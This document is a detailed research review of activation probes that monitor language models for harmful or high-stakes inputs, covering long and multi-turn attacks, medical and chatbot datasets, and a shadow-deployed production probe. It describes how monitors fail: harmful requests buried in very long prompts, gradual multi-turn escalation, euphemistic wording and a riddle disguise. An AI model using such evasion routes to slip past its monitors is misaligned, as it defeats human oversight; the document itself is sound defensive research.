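The direct solution is to include long prompts in the training data. This reduced the attention probe's miss rate on long attacks from 87.9% to 1.3%, so the pooling rule can handle long inputs once the probe has learned suitable weights. However, including long prompts made training cost 22 times as much.

Most of the extra overhead comes from moving data. A developer usually computes the activations once and keeps them in memory throughout training, but this is impractical for very long prompts. For a million-token prompt, one layer of a model with activations the size of Llama-3.3-70B's would produce about 8 billion numbers, or roughly 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. The training program therefore has to keep moving activations in and out of the processors' memory.

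Running the finished probe is much easier. For an attention probe, Kramár and colleagues derive a way to update the weighted mean as each token arrives:

new mean = old mean + β × (new value − old mean)

Here β is the new token's weight divided by the total weight of all tokens so far, including the new one. The monitor needs to store only the current mean and total weight for each head, so the work per token doesn't grow with prompt length. Rolling-means attention needs only the last ten tokens and the highest window score so far.

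### Attacks that develop over several turns

Better pooling helped less with conversations that begin innocently and gradually become malicious. Rolling-means attention missed 26% of these attacks, compared with 36% for plain attention and 63% for the linear mean. It also flagged 11% of the multi-turn hard negatives, which are synthetic conversations about security that never become malicious. Plain attention flagged 3%. The running average caught nearly all the attacks, but it also flagged three-quarters of the harmless conversations.

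The long prompts contain an explicit attack request, so the probe only has to detect it. In the multi-turn conversations, no single message may reveal the intent, and a rule based on the most suspicious window cannot combine clues from several windows. The activations of later tokens can reflect earlier turns, but the probe must have learned how malicious intent appears in them, and the training set contained only 41 multi-turn attacks. Training on long prompts also made little difference, and the attention probe still missed 29% of multi-turn attacks.

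On short hard negatives, rolling-means attention flagged 7% of harmless requests, about half as many as the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Attackers who reworded their requests to avoid detection got some past every classifier in the study.

### How certain the Gemini results are

Some of the comparisons rest on few examples. Kramár and colleagues give two sizes for the set of long attacks, 1,718 in a table of test sets and 436 after removing requests that overlapped with the training data. Their error rates fit neither number, but nearly all are consistent with 231 attacks. If there were 231, rolling-means attention missed seven, and its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5% to 6%. The false-alarm rates on multi-turn hard negatives are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests a set of 61 conversations. Rates of 11% and 3% would then mean seven false alarms and two.

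The difference between 88% and 3% on long attacks is far too large to be noise, but the small differences between the best classifiers may be noise. Kramár and colleagues combine the error rates into a single test error, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. This error is 2.0% for the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.4% for the attention probe trained on long prompts, 2.5% for the AlphaEvolve design, 2.6% for rolling-means attention and 3.5% for plain attention. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, and many overlap.

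The researchers trained each probe design with 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on the validation data. A probe's interval shows how much the result would change if they repeated this with another 100 starting points, while the prompted classifier's interval shows the uncertainty from a limited test set. The limited test set makes the probes' results uncertain too, so their intervals are probably too narrow.

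Rolling-means attention beat plain attention in more than 99.6% of resamples of the training runs, but it beat the AlphaEvolve design in only 51%. Kramár and colleagues chose rolling-means attention partly because of its test results, so those results may be slightly better than it would achieve on new data.

The combined test error can also hide a serious weakness. Plain attention misses 88% of long attacks, yet its test error is lower than that of the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model. An operator whose users often submit entire software projects would need to check the error rate on long prompts separately.

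### Concentrated and scattered evidence

Averaging over tokens was among the best scoring rules in McKenzie and colleagues' tests, but among the worst in Kramár and colleagues' tests on long attacks. The results are compatible because the texts differ in how concentrated the evidence is. Much of a medical report may bear on the stakes, so averaging combines many weak clues and cancels out some of the noise. When one harmful request is inserted into a million tokens of unrelated code, averaging dilutes the only evidence until it barely affects the score.

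The different measures may also explain some of the contrast. McKenzie and colleagues compared the rules mainly by AUROC, whereas Kramár and colleagues used fixed thresholds, so if scores generally fall on long prompts, attacks that drop below the threshold count as missed.

The choice between the better rules matters much less when the training and test data come from the same source. Kramár and colleagues also compared their designs on public datasets about truthfulness, ethics and news, using the open model Gemma-2 9B. Plain attention had a median AUROC of 0.983, and rolling-means attention, which keeps only the best window, had 0.979. Rolling-means attention was therefore only slightly worse on ordinary text, and it was much better on very long prompts.

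The main test sets in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) are mid-length conversations about chemical and biological weapons, averaging about 3,000 tokens. Harmless expert discussions share many technical terms with harmful requests, so rules that rely on a few high-scoring tokens tend to raise false alarms.

Their method averages the scores in every 16-token window, then takes the mean of the eight highest averages instead of just the highest. Training also penalises sharp variation in scores within harmless texts. At a 1% false positive rate, the probe caught about 36% more harmful conversations than a strong earlier method that also scores text as it arrives. On the test sets of McKenzie and colleagues, where conversations average about 300 tokens, it did slightly worse than the best other probe.

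The windows overlap, so a single very high-scoring token raises 16 of them and can account for all of the top eight. The average of those eight may therefore reflect only one piece of evidence. The penalty during training may explain part of the improvement. He and colleagues think their method did less well on the high-stakes sets partly because the conversations are shorter and partly because the concept is more loosely defined.

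Other work from 2026 also finds that the best rule varies with the task:

- **Errors in long answers.** *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) tests detectors of false statements in answers with an average length of up to 983 tokens. Taking the maximum of each learned feature did best in all six conditions. With the longest answers, it beat probes that use one fixed position by 7 to 22 points of AUROC, on a scale of 100. A false statement can appear anywhere in a long answer, and the rest may be correct.
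- **Truthfulness and sentiment.** In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the maximum did worse than the last token in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 AUROC on truthfulness. The mean was slightly better than the last token for the sentiment of reviews, but the difference was not statistically significant.
- **Company reporting.** *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compares rules for detecting environmental, social and governance topics. The last token worked best for environmental topics and the maximum for the other two.

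All of these comparisons use much shorter inputs than the Gemini study. Checkervarty used softmax weighting throughout and cut conversations off at 1,024 tokens, so his results don't show how much synthetic data a probe needs for very long inputs.

A developer can also change the input text instead of the pooling rule. David and Fomin added a short instruction to the end of each input, asking the language model to classify what it had just processed. This should make the later activations more likely to contain a summary relevant to the probe. The instruction improved the average AUROC for every pooling rule they tested, with the largest gains where the original probe was weak. The best wording depended on the pooling rule, so a developer has to test the two together. The model must also process the added tokens, which slightly reduces the compute advantage that makes probes attractive.

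## Medical notes, consultations and mental-health posts

Three of the six external datasets concern health: MT Samples (medical reports), MTS Dialog (doctor–patient conversations) and Mental Health (social-media posts). Probes trained on synthetic messages work well on the reports and conversations but poorly on the posts.

### How the texts differ from synthetic messages

A typical MT Samples document is an operative note that names the medical specialty and lists the diagnoses before and after surgery. It records what happened and contains no request. Checkervarty's high-stakes example is a cardiac catheterisation on a patient with a severely underdeveloped left heart, and the low-stakes example is a routine endoscopy.

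In MTS Dialog, a doctor takes a patient's history over many short turns. The stakes depend on the patient's condition, which the reader may have to piece together from several answers. For example, one patient has metastatic cancer with side effects that limit treatment, while another is a new patient with no chronic problems.

The Mental Health posts are closer in average length to the synthetic messages, but they range from a few words to long personal accounts. Users wrote them for other people, not for a language model.

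McKenzie and colleagues based 764 of their 8,000 synthetic messages on situations involving healthcare professionals and patients, but none of those messages is a clinical document or a consultation.

### Results on reports and consultations

Checkervarty trained probes on Gemma-3-27B with 590 synthetic examples and averaged the results over four writing models. The AUROC was 0.980 on MT Samples and 0.964 on MTS Dialog. With only 80 examples, it was 0.974 and 0.959.

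The prompts used to generate the training examples described the test data, so the training set included synthetic clinical documents and consultations. Results were less reliable when the prompts only defined "high-stakes" and gave an example. Curves fitted to those results levelled off between 0.78 and 1.00 on MT Samples, depending on which model wrote the examples, and between 0.89 and 0.93 on MTS Dialog. When the prompts included the description, all the curves levelled off between 0.96 and 0.98.

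Removing the synthetic consultations from the training set did not hurt performance on MTS Dialog. Without the synthetic clinical documents, the probe still achieved about 95% of its usual improvement on MT Samples. But each reduced set still contained the other kind of medical text, so these results do not show that non-medical examples alone would have been enough.

McKenzie and colleagues tested their probes under harder conditions, because the training data contained no medical notes or consultations. They describe the results on both clinical datasets as roughly in line with those of prompted and fine-tuned classifiers. The probe's AUROC averages 0.916 over all six datasets. It is 0.95 on HH-RLHF and 0.90 on Aya Redteaming, so it must average about 0.91 on the other four. Those four include Mental Health, where the probe did badly, so its AUROC on the two clinical datasets was probably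 somewhat higher. MT Samples was the only dataset on which the probe's TPR at 1% FPR was not low.

The MTS Dialog figures are uncertain because the test set is small. Its 43 high-stakes and 43 low-stakes conversations form 1,849 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.964 means the probe ranks about 67 of them in the wrong order. Each conversation belongs to 43 pairs, so two badly misjudged conversations could account for all the errors. A standard formula gives a 95% margin of about ±0.04, compared with ±0.01 for MT Samples, so the difference between the two datasets' scores could easily be due to chance. Averaging over four writing models does not remove this uncertainty, because all the probes scored the same 86 conversations.

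Checkervarty's 1,024-token limit must have cut off the end of many longer reports. The high AUROC suggests that the opening of a report, where an operative note lists its diagnoses, usually makes the stakes clear.

### The failure on mental-health posts

On the Mental Health dataset, the attention probe did worse than every prompted and fine-tuned classifier, including those with only a billion parameters. The softmax probe beat only one of them, a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B. Both probes were badly calibrated. McKenzie and colleagues say they do not know why the probes did so badly, but describe two types of error.

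One problem is that the probe raises false alarms on very short posts with no context, such as "What's the schedule?" and "Seriously kidding". Many of the synthetic messages are only about 20 words long, but GPT-4o wrote each of them about a specific situation. The very short posts describe no situation, so the probe had no similar examples to learn from in training.

The other is false alarms on longer posts about depression in which the writer also discusses ways of coping or minor details, or is polite and optimistic. One writer says "my depression makes me want to kill myself", then describes a way of venting, hopes readers will like the results, and thanks them for reading.

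GPT-4o must have rated this post as low-stakes, since it counts as a false alarm. It may have taken the coping and politeness as signs that the author was safe, while the probe responded to the mention of suicide. Many clinicians would want a monitor to flag such a post, so some of the probe's apparent errors may be labeling mistakes. But labeling mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole failure, because the human annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of the Mental Health posts they checked, compared with 87% across all six datasets.

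The synthetic data cannot be the whole explanation either, because the fine-tuned classifiers learned from the same messages and nearly all did better. However, matching the tone within each pair of messages may have affected the probes more than the classifiers. Matching removes tone as a shortcut, but it could also teach a probe to ignore distress, which can be direct evidence of danger in a mental-health post. Such a probe would miss serious posts, but McKenzie and colleagues describe only false alarms and do not say how often the probe missed serious posts.

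Checkervarty's ceiling does not cover Mental Health. If a probe trained on the posts themselves did well, the synthetic messages would be the cause of the poor transfer. If it did badly, the cause might be the choice of layer, the pooling rule or inconsistent labels.

More specific labels would also help. *CRADLE Bench* (2025), a test set for detecting mental-health crises, has clinician labels for seven dangers, including passive and active suicidal thoughts, self-harm, domestic violence and child abuse. It also has labels for timing. Developers could use labels like these, but not a single stakes rating, to check whether a probe misses one kind of crisis or confuses past danger with present danger.

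### What "high-stakes" means in a clinic

McKenzie and colleagues define "high-stakes" by the harm a model's output could cause. In a hospital, the term could also refer to the risk of a procedure, the severity of an illness or how soon the patient needs help. A patient with advanced cancer may be attending a routine appointment, and an allergic reaction that looks mild may need treatment within minutes. An operative note can describe a dangerous procedure that is already over. When a patient asks a routine question about a blood thinner, the danger comes from the model giving the wrong dose.

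Clinicians have more precise scales for urgency. The Emergency Severity Index, which nurses use to prioritise emergency patients, runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) used four levels: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, and go to an emergency department. Even with these definitions, half of the paper's 60 cases had two acceptable answers.

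Probes trained on the activations of three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters also identified the emergencies, with an AUROC between 0.95 and 1.00, so the activations contain a great deal of information about urgency. Each probe was trained on 59 cases and tested on the remaining one, and this was repeated for every case, so the training and test cases came from the same small collection. The result does not show whether the probes would transfer to real patients' messages.

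It also does not show that the probe detects urgency itself, because alarming vocabulary and serious illness usually occur together. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, measured a version of this link in conversations between triage nurses and patients. They had two language models list the clinical warning signs that appeared after the opening exchange of each conversation, and counted those that both models found. In conversations written by clinicians, the most urgent cases averaged 5.0 warning signs and the least urgent averaged 0.8. In conversations written by language models, the averages were 3.8 and 1.8. A classifier that only counted warning signs could therefore separate many of the most urgent cases from the least urgent.

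The stakes datasets make this easier by leaving out every text with a middling rating. When Srirag and colleagues tested prompted models on all five urgency levels, the models did much worse. On 50 simulated conversations, the best model's agreement with the correct level was 0.295, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while three clinicians each scored at least 0.887. The models relied mainly on the opening exchange, where the patient states the main complaint, and removing later turns made almost no difference to their accuracy. A patient who reports chest pain and then turns out to have a strained muscle would be a difficult case for such a model. Srirag and colleagues did not test probes, which might make different mistakes.

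The high scores on MT Samples and MTS Dialog could therefore largely reflect the names of serious diseases and procedures. The maximum pooling rules did nearly as well as the best rules on MTS Dialog, which fits this explanation.

A better test would compare reports within one specialty, such as those on a complicated heart operation and a routine heart check-up. It would also include negated findings, since a phrase like "no chest pain and no suicidal thoughts" contains alarming words but is reassuring. A probe that only detects serious diagnoses could still help a hospital choose which documents to review more closely, but it could miss a dangerous dosing error in an otherwise ordinary note.

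### Following instructions about a health document

Two of Checkervarty's instruction-following tests use HealthContradict, a collection of yes-or-no health questions with documents that support or contradict a given answer. Each test contains pairs of replies to the same question and document. Only one reply in each pair follows the user's instruction, so medical vocabulary does not help predict the label.

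In one test, the user tells the model either to rely on the document or to assume that it is wrong, and the incorrect reply gives the opposite of the required answer. In the other, the user asks a second question with a new document, and the incorrect reply repeats the answer to the first question. Checkervarty reports the following AUROCs, averaged over four writing models:

| Test | 80 synthetic examples | 590 synthetic examples |
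|---|---|---|
| Relying on or disregarding a document | 0.654 | 0.810 |
| Switching to a new document | 0.649 | 0.828 |

With about 200 replies in each test, the margin of error is roughly ±0.06, so neither test is clearly harder. Both results are far below the ceiling of about 0.98 for instruction-following.

Simple algebra shows why relying on or disregarding a document is harder to detect than stakes. Let d be +1 if the document supports "yes" and −1 if it supports "no". Let i be +1 if the user says to rely on the document and −1 if the user says to disregard it. Let r be +1 if the reply is "yes" and −1 if it is "no". The reply follows the instruction exactly when d × i × r = +1. For example, if the document supports "yes" and the user says to disregard it, the correct reply is "no", so d × i × r = 1 × (−1) × (−1) = +1.

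Suppose that all eight combinations are equally common and that the activations contain only d, i and r. Each of the three numbers then averages zero among the four correct combinations and also among the four incorrect ones. Any weighted sum of the three therefore has the same average for correct and incorrect replies, so a linear probe cannot separate them. It can succeed only if the language model has already combined the three into a feature for whether the reply matches the instruction. A probe for stakes does not need such a combined feature, because a serious diagnosis and a risky procedure can each raise the score separately.

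The high ceiling suggests that Gemma computes something like this matching feature, but whether a probe learns it from synthetic examples depends heavily on which model wrote them. For relying on or disregarding a document, the fitted curves levelled off at 0.53 for the worst writing model and 0.97 for the best. The averages in the table therefore combine probes that worked well with others that were close to useless.

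Medical content does not seem to be the main obstacle, because the two health tests had AUROCs within the range of the four instruction-following tests on other subjects (0.784 to 0.884).

### Detecting false medical statements

Srirag and colleagues note that privacy rules make large collections of real triage conversations unavailable. There may be no published study yet that trains a probe on synthetic clinical notes and tests it on real patient records. The closest is probably *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026), which trained probes to detect whether an answer to a medical question is correct.

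They took 500 questions from MedQA, a collection based on the US medical licensing exam, and paired each with a correct and an incorrect answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote each pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's message, an abbreviated clinical note and casual internet language. The researchers trained the probes on 400 of the questions in textbook style, then tested them on the other 100 in every style. They also tested them, without further training, on 84 questions that members of the public had posted online and verified clinicians had answered:

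| Language model | AUROC on textbook-style questions | AUROC on patients' own questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.733 | 0.542 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.768 | 0.606 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.795 | 0.695 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.802 | 0.680 |

The probes on the two larger models kept part of their accuracy on human writing, but the probe on the smallest model did little better than chance. Even on textbook-style questions, these AUROCs are well below those for stakes. Judging whether an answer is correct takes medical knowledge that small models may lack, and incorrect answers can use the same words as correct ones.

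Mishra and colleagues changed one thing at a time, so they could compare different kinds of distribution shift. Changing the style lowered AUROC by an average of 0.095, with the largest drop on clinical notes. Training on all four styles recovered about 0.06 of AUROC on the three styles other than textbook prose. Testing on medical specialties left out of training lowered AUROC by only 0.03.

Switching to another exam collection had a larger effect, lowering the AUROC by 0.12 on medical questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and by 0.21 on MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance questions. Rewriting 100 of the Indian questions in the MedQA format made no difference. By elimination, Mishra and colleagues suspect that the drop comes from how exam writers wrote the incorrect answers, but they did not test this directly. If they are right, the probe had partly learned how one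 exam's wrong answers differ from its right ones.

The probes were also badly calibrated. On average, their scores differed from how often answers were actually correct by 0.34, and adjusting the scores with labelled examples reduced the difference to 0.135. For one language model, the best threshold ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the writing style, so a threshold chosen on textbook prose could be useless on clinical notes. Mishra and colleagues conclude that a probe with an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.80 is not good enough to monitor a system that patients use.

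## Chatbot conversations

Two of the six external datasets consist of messages that people wrote to a chatbot. McKenzie and colleagues' probes, trained on synthetic messages, have AUROCs of 0.95 on Anthropic HH-RLHF and 0.90 on Aya Redteaming, so they usually rank high-stakes texts above low-stakes ones. Probes do worse when false alarms must be rare, and in some tests that require classifying the chatbot's reply instead of the user's situation.

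### How the datasets compare with ordinary traffic

HH-RLHF contains about 160,000 English conversations between people and an AI assistant, with people's judgements of which replies were better. Some users wanted ordinary help, while others tested whether the assistant would do something harmful. Checkervarty says the subjects range from trivia nights to euthanasia, self-harm, weapons and legal trouble.

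Aya Redteaming contains single prompts in several languages, with an average length of only 23 tokens. People wrote them specifically to provoke harmful answers.

HH-RLHF is closer to ordinary chatbot use because it has multi-turn conversations and many harmless requests, but harmful requests are far more common in it than in real traffic. The conversations date from 2022 or earlier, and few include the long documents that people now paste into chatbots.

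Every prompt in Aya was meant to provoke, so the low-stakes half consists largely of provocations that GPT-4o rated as minor, not recipes or homework questions. These are harder to separate from high-stakes prompts, which may partly explain the lower AUROC.

### Results on HH-RLHF

The attention and softmax probes did better on HH-RLHF than the fine-tuned classifiers. But at low false positive rates, the probes and the fine-tuned classifiers caught far fewer high-stakes conversations than the prompted classifier did.

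A few low-stakes conversations with very high scores would produce this pattern. A question about a murder mystery, for example, might use many of the same words as a real threat. McKenzie and colleagues do not report which conversations caused the false alarms.

Checkervarty's probes on Gemma-3-27B reached 0.969 on the same test set with 590 synthetic examples, and 0.937 with 80. Describing the test data in the training prompts mattered less here than for medical reports. Without the description, the fitted curves still levelled off between 0.95 and 1.00. One likely reason is that the general prompts asked for short exchanges between a user and an assistant, which resemble HH-RLHF.

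Wording can also make a probe miss danger. When McKenzie and colleagues wrote difficult messages by hand, their probe failed on prompts that described unethical acts in ethical language, such as a call for "responsible money laundering". Humour and phrases that play down a problem, such as "minor wound", also sometimes lowered the score of a high-stakes message.

### Why Aya is hard to label

On Aya, the probe did better than every other classifier except the prompted Llama-3.3-70B, which is the same language model the probe uses. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the boundary between high and low stakes is especially unclear in this dataset, and that language models may differ in where they place it.

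Several kinds of harm make the boundary unclear:

- **Psychological harm.** Someone might ask for a message that will make a former partner feel worthless. Nobody is in physical danger, and how much harm the message does depends on who reads it.
- **Hate speech.** A request for a joke about an ethnic group may be short and casual. One person may see it as merely offensive, while another may count its contribution to discrimination as significant harm.
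- **Cultural references.** A prompt may mention a local politician, a historical massacre or a regional insult. A reader who doesn't recognise the reference may see nothing serious in it, and a 23-token prompt rarely explains it.

The human annotators agreed with each other 58% of the time on Aya, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. But they checked only about 20 prompts, so the margin of error is roughly 22 percentage points either way.

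The probe may match GPT-4o's labels more closely than people do. If the scores of high-stakes and low-stakes prompts follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to about 82% accuracy at the best threshold. The human annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 75% of prompts. The difference is small enough to be noise, but it could also mean that language models classify these prompts more like one another than like people.

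This could explain the probe's success only if Llama-3.3-70B draws the boundary roughly where GPT-4o does, since GPT-4o supplied the labels. A simpler explanation is that a 70-billion-parameter model recognises more languages and references than the smaller models in the comparison. Testing probes on several models of similar size could help distinguish these explanations, but McKenzie and colleagues report only averages across six datasets for their probes on other models.

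### Judging the reply instead of the situation

"High-stakes" describes the situation, so the label stays the same whether the chatbot helps, refuses or gives bad advice. An operator may also want to know whether the reply is harmful. If a user asks how to poison a neighbour's dog, the situation is high-stakes however the chatbot responds, but the reply is harmful only if it explains how to do it.

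For this second concept, Checkervarty counted a reply as harmful if following it could plausibly damage someone's wellbeing, including their mental health or finances. He built four test sets for it. The AUROCs are again averages over the four writing models:

| Test set | Harmless and harmful replies | Conversations | 80 examples | 590 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Dilemmas | An AI system with an institutional role protects people, or sacrifices their wellbeing for revenue or efficiency | 136 | 0.863 | 0.930 |
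| Daily-Dilemmas | Advice on a personal dilemma protects people, or costs someone a relationship, reputation or livelihood | 196 | 0.946 | 0.971 |
| Refusal | The reply declines a harmful request, or carries it out | 400 | 0.924 | 0.929 |
| Ant-HH | The reply helps with a harmless request, or with a damaging one | 134 | 0.717 | 0.736 |

In the first three sets, both replies in a pair answer the same user message, so a probe that tracks only the topic has a chance-level AUROC. The pairing also lowers the AUROC of a probe that detects harmful replies but still reacts to the topic. Suppose an alarming topic adds 3 to the probe's score, a mild topic adds nothing, and a harmful reply adds 2. The harmful and harmless replies then score 5 and 3 on the alarming topic, and 2 and 0 on the mild one. The probe ranks the replies correctly within each topic, but the harmful reply on the mild topic scores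 below the harmless reply on the alarming one, so the AUROC is 0.75 instead of 1.

Pairing cannot remove shortcuts in the replies. Every harmless reply in the Refusal set is a templated refusal, which creates the same shortcut as in the instruction-following test on refusals. The two dilemma sets are better evidence that the probe detects harm, because both replies in each pair recommend a course of action.

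A probe also needs the user's message to interpret some replies. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes attackers who disguised instructions for making hydrochloric acid as a riddle about "winter's breath". The reply looks harmless without the user's message. Testers found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries when a language-model classifier judged replies together with the user's messages. An earlier system that judged messages and replies separately had 13 in 695,000, about twice the rate, but two cases are too few for a precise comparison. A probe on the model's own activations has this context automatically, because the activations for the reply reflect the user's message.

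### The weak result on Ant-HH

Ant-HH takes its harmless conversations from HH-RLHF and its harmful ones from a related collection in which people tried to make an assistant misbehave. The two groups have different user messages, so a probe could use the topic to tell them apart. Yet the AUROC is only 0.736, compared with at least 0.929 on the paired sets. With 134 conversations, the margin of error is about ±0.08, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

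Some of the labels are probably wrong. Claude Opus 5 reviewed them and rejected about a sixth of the contested ones, mostly because they reflected the user's request instead of the assistant's reply. For example, a conversation in which the assistant politely avoids helping with a scam might be labeled "harmful", and a probe that correctly classified the reply would be scored as wrong.

On the pessimistic assumption that a sixth of all 134 labels are wrong and every error is a harmless reply labelled harmful, a third of the positives would be mislabelled. If a perfect probe scored these like any other harmless reply, its AUROC would be 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2, or 0.83. Label errors of this kind could therefore explain much of the shortfall, but probably not all.

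The synthetic examples also seem to misrepresent Ant-HH. Examples written for one of the other test sets produced a better probe on Ant-HH than examples written for Ant-HH itself, whichever model wrote them. When Claude Opus 5 read the real conversations and wrote new prompts for generating training data, the fitted curves levelled off between 0.87 and 0.92. A developer could not do this before deployment, and Claude had access to the test conversations as well as the development ones.

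With real examples from the same sources, the fitted curve approaches the ceiling, but the probe may only have learned to identify which collection each conversation came from.

### From curated prompts to real users' prompts

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) tested how well probes transfer between BeaverTails, a curated set of safety prompts, and Toxic-Chat, which contains prompts from real chatbot users. They selected 1,000 prompts from each, had six language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters reply to them, and used Llama Guard, a safety classifier, to label each exchange safe or unsafe. They then trained probes on 600 prompts from one collection and tested them on 200 from the other. Going from BeaverTails to Toxic-Chat resembles going from a developer's examples to real traffic, although neither collection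 is synthetic.

The main purpose of the study was to reuse a probe on a different language model. This normally fails because each model arranges its activations differently. Bakker and Louizos therefore describe each activation by its angles to the activations of a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors:

angle(u, v) = arccos(u · v / (|u| |v|))

As a toy example, suppose a reply's activation is (1.73, 1) and the two anchors' activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The angles between the reply and the anchors are 30° and 60°. A second model might represent the same text with every vector turned by 90°, putting the reply at (−1, 1.73) and the anchors at (0, 1) and (−1, 0). A probe that used the first coordinate would get 1.73 from one model and −1 from the other, but the angles are the same in both.

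In the main method, Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all layers into one long vector before measuring the angles. With 600 anchors, the probe receives 600 numbers from any model. The new model has to process the anchor prompts once, but nobody has to label its replies. The average AUROCs were:

| Training and test prompts | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe, new model |
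|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails only | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.811 |
| Toxic-Chat only | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.816 |
| BeaverTails to Toxic-Chat | 0.727 | 0.702 | 0.643 |
| Toxic-Chat to BeaverTails | 0.839 | 0.855 | 0.758 |

Changing the prompts hurt performance even when the language model stayed the same. Training the ordinary probe on BeaverTails instead of Toxic-Chat lowered its AUROC on Toxic-Chat by 0.16, and the reverse swap lowered its AUROC on BeaverTails by 0.13.

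Toxic-Chat is the harder test set even for probes trained on it, which explains some of the difference between the two directions of transfer. Training on real users' prompts still transferred better after adjusting for this. The probe trained on Toxic-Chat kept 73% of the directly trained probe's advantage over random guessing (0.5) on BeaverTails, while the probe trained on BeaverTails kept 59% on Toxic-Chat.

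Anchoring made little difference when only the prompts changed. When the model changed too, choosing the source model by its performance on other labelled models raised the AUROC from 0.758 to 0.796 on BeaverTails, but only from 0.643 to 0.651 on Toxic-Chat.

Despite these averages, a monitor might catch few unsafe replies. The researchers used a variant of the method that averages each anchor's activations over the model's reply, and moved a BeaverTails probe to both a new model and Toxic-Chat. At a 10% false positive rate, the probe caught 17.9% of unsafe replies, compared with 10% for random flagging.

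Bakker and Louizos found that Toxic-Chat prompts lie slightly farther from the BeaverTails anchors than BeaverTails prompts do from the Toxic-Chat anchors. To improve coverage, they took half the anchors from each collection. This raised the 17.9% to 28.7%. AUROC rose from 0.610 to 0.646 on Toxic-Chat but fell from 0.706 to 0.665 on BeaverTails, so poor anchor coverage is at most part of the problem.

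The test sets are small and most of the models gave few unsafe replies, so modest differences may be noise. The labels also reflect Llama Guard's judgement rather than human ratings.

### Probes on live traffic

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports results from a probe that Anthropic ran on production traffic. The probe detects exchanges that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a much narrower concept than high-stakes situations. Its training exchanges are synthetic and follow a "constitution", a document that defines harmful and permitted content.

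For offline tests, the researchers trained a probe on activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. They replaced the original labels with graded scores from a fine-tuned classifier, although ordinary labels worked about as well. Using more than a quarter of the training exchanges did not improve the probe.

The probe has to score a reply while the model is still writing it, but each training label covers a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless chemistry lesson, but only one later includes instructions for making a nerve agent. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 0.5, because the two labels conflict.

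To avoid this, the researchers weight the penalty at each position by e^z, where z is the smoothed score before the sigmoid. Within one exchange, a position with z = 4 gets about 3,000 times the weight of a position with z = −4. The probe therefore incurs almost no penalty for scoring the opening as harmless, but a very large one for a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange. Weighting and smoothing each reduced the number of successful attacks, and the two together worked best.

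The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people tried to obtain dangerous information. They set the threshold so that the probe would flag 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded, nearly matching the rate for a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the fine-tuned classifiers did, so a probe with a low false-alarm rate on general chat can have a higher one on scientists' questions.

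The production trial ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It was a shadow deployment, so the system scored exchanges without blocking any. A probe on Sonnet 4.5 screened every exchange and sent suspicious ones to a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combined the two scores. For every million exchanges, the probe sent about 55,000 to Haiku, and the full system would have refused about 500.

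If attacks were as rare as these figures indicate, nearly all of the 55,000 alarms were false, and the probe's false positive rate was close to 5.5%, well below the 20% to 40% that McKenzie and colleagues suggest for a first filter. The second stage then removed more than 99% of the alarms.

The combination works partly because the two classifiers make different mistakes. On the recorded attacks, the rankings of the probe and the fine-tuned Haiku classifier agreed less with each other than the rankings of two fine-tuned classifiers did. McKenzie and colleagues saw a similar benefit when they combined their probe with a fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B. Gemma alone did worse than the probe, but the combination did better than either.

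The trial does not show how many attacks the system missed, because nobody knows how many the traffic contained. To estimate this, the researchers had people attack the system about 198,000 times over roughly 1,700 hours. One attack obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions, and none worked on all eight. This is strong evidence that the full system resists attacks, but it does not show how well the probe would detect them without the second classifier.

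The study also gives some evidence about whether thresholds transfer between real chat logs. The researchers set the thresholds of two earlier systems, which used fine-tuned classifiers without probes, to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. Both rates were below the target, whereas in the Gemini study some thresholds set on short prompts flagged most harmless long ones. A developer can therefore use a public chat log to roughly estimate the false alarm rate on similar traffic before deployment, even without real attacks to measure detection.

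## Tool-use transcripts

A tool-use transcript records a language model calling other software on a user's behalf, for example to look up a price or send an email. ToolACE is the only tool-use dataset among the six external ones, and Checkervarty's high-stakes probes did worst on it.

### What a transcript contains

The developer gives the model a system prompt, which describes its job, and a list of functions it may call. When a request needs outside data or an action, the model writes a function's name and arguments in a fixed format. Software then runs the function and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. In this invented example, the agent works for a brokerage:

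| Part | Example | Counterpart in the synthetic messages of McKenzie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Manage client portfolios. Act on live prices without asking for confirmation. | None |
| Function definitions | get_price(ticker) returns the latest price; place_order(ticker, side, quantity) buys or sells shares | None |
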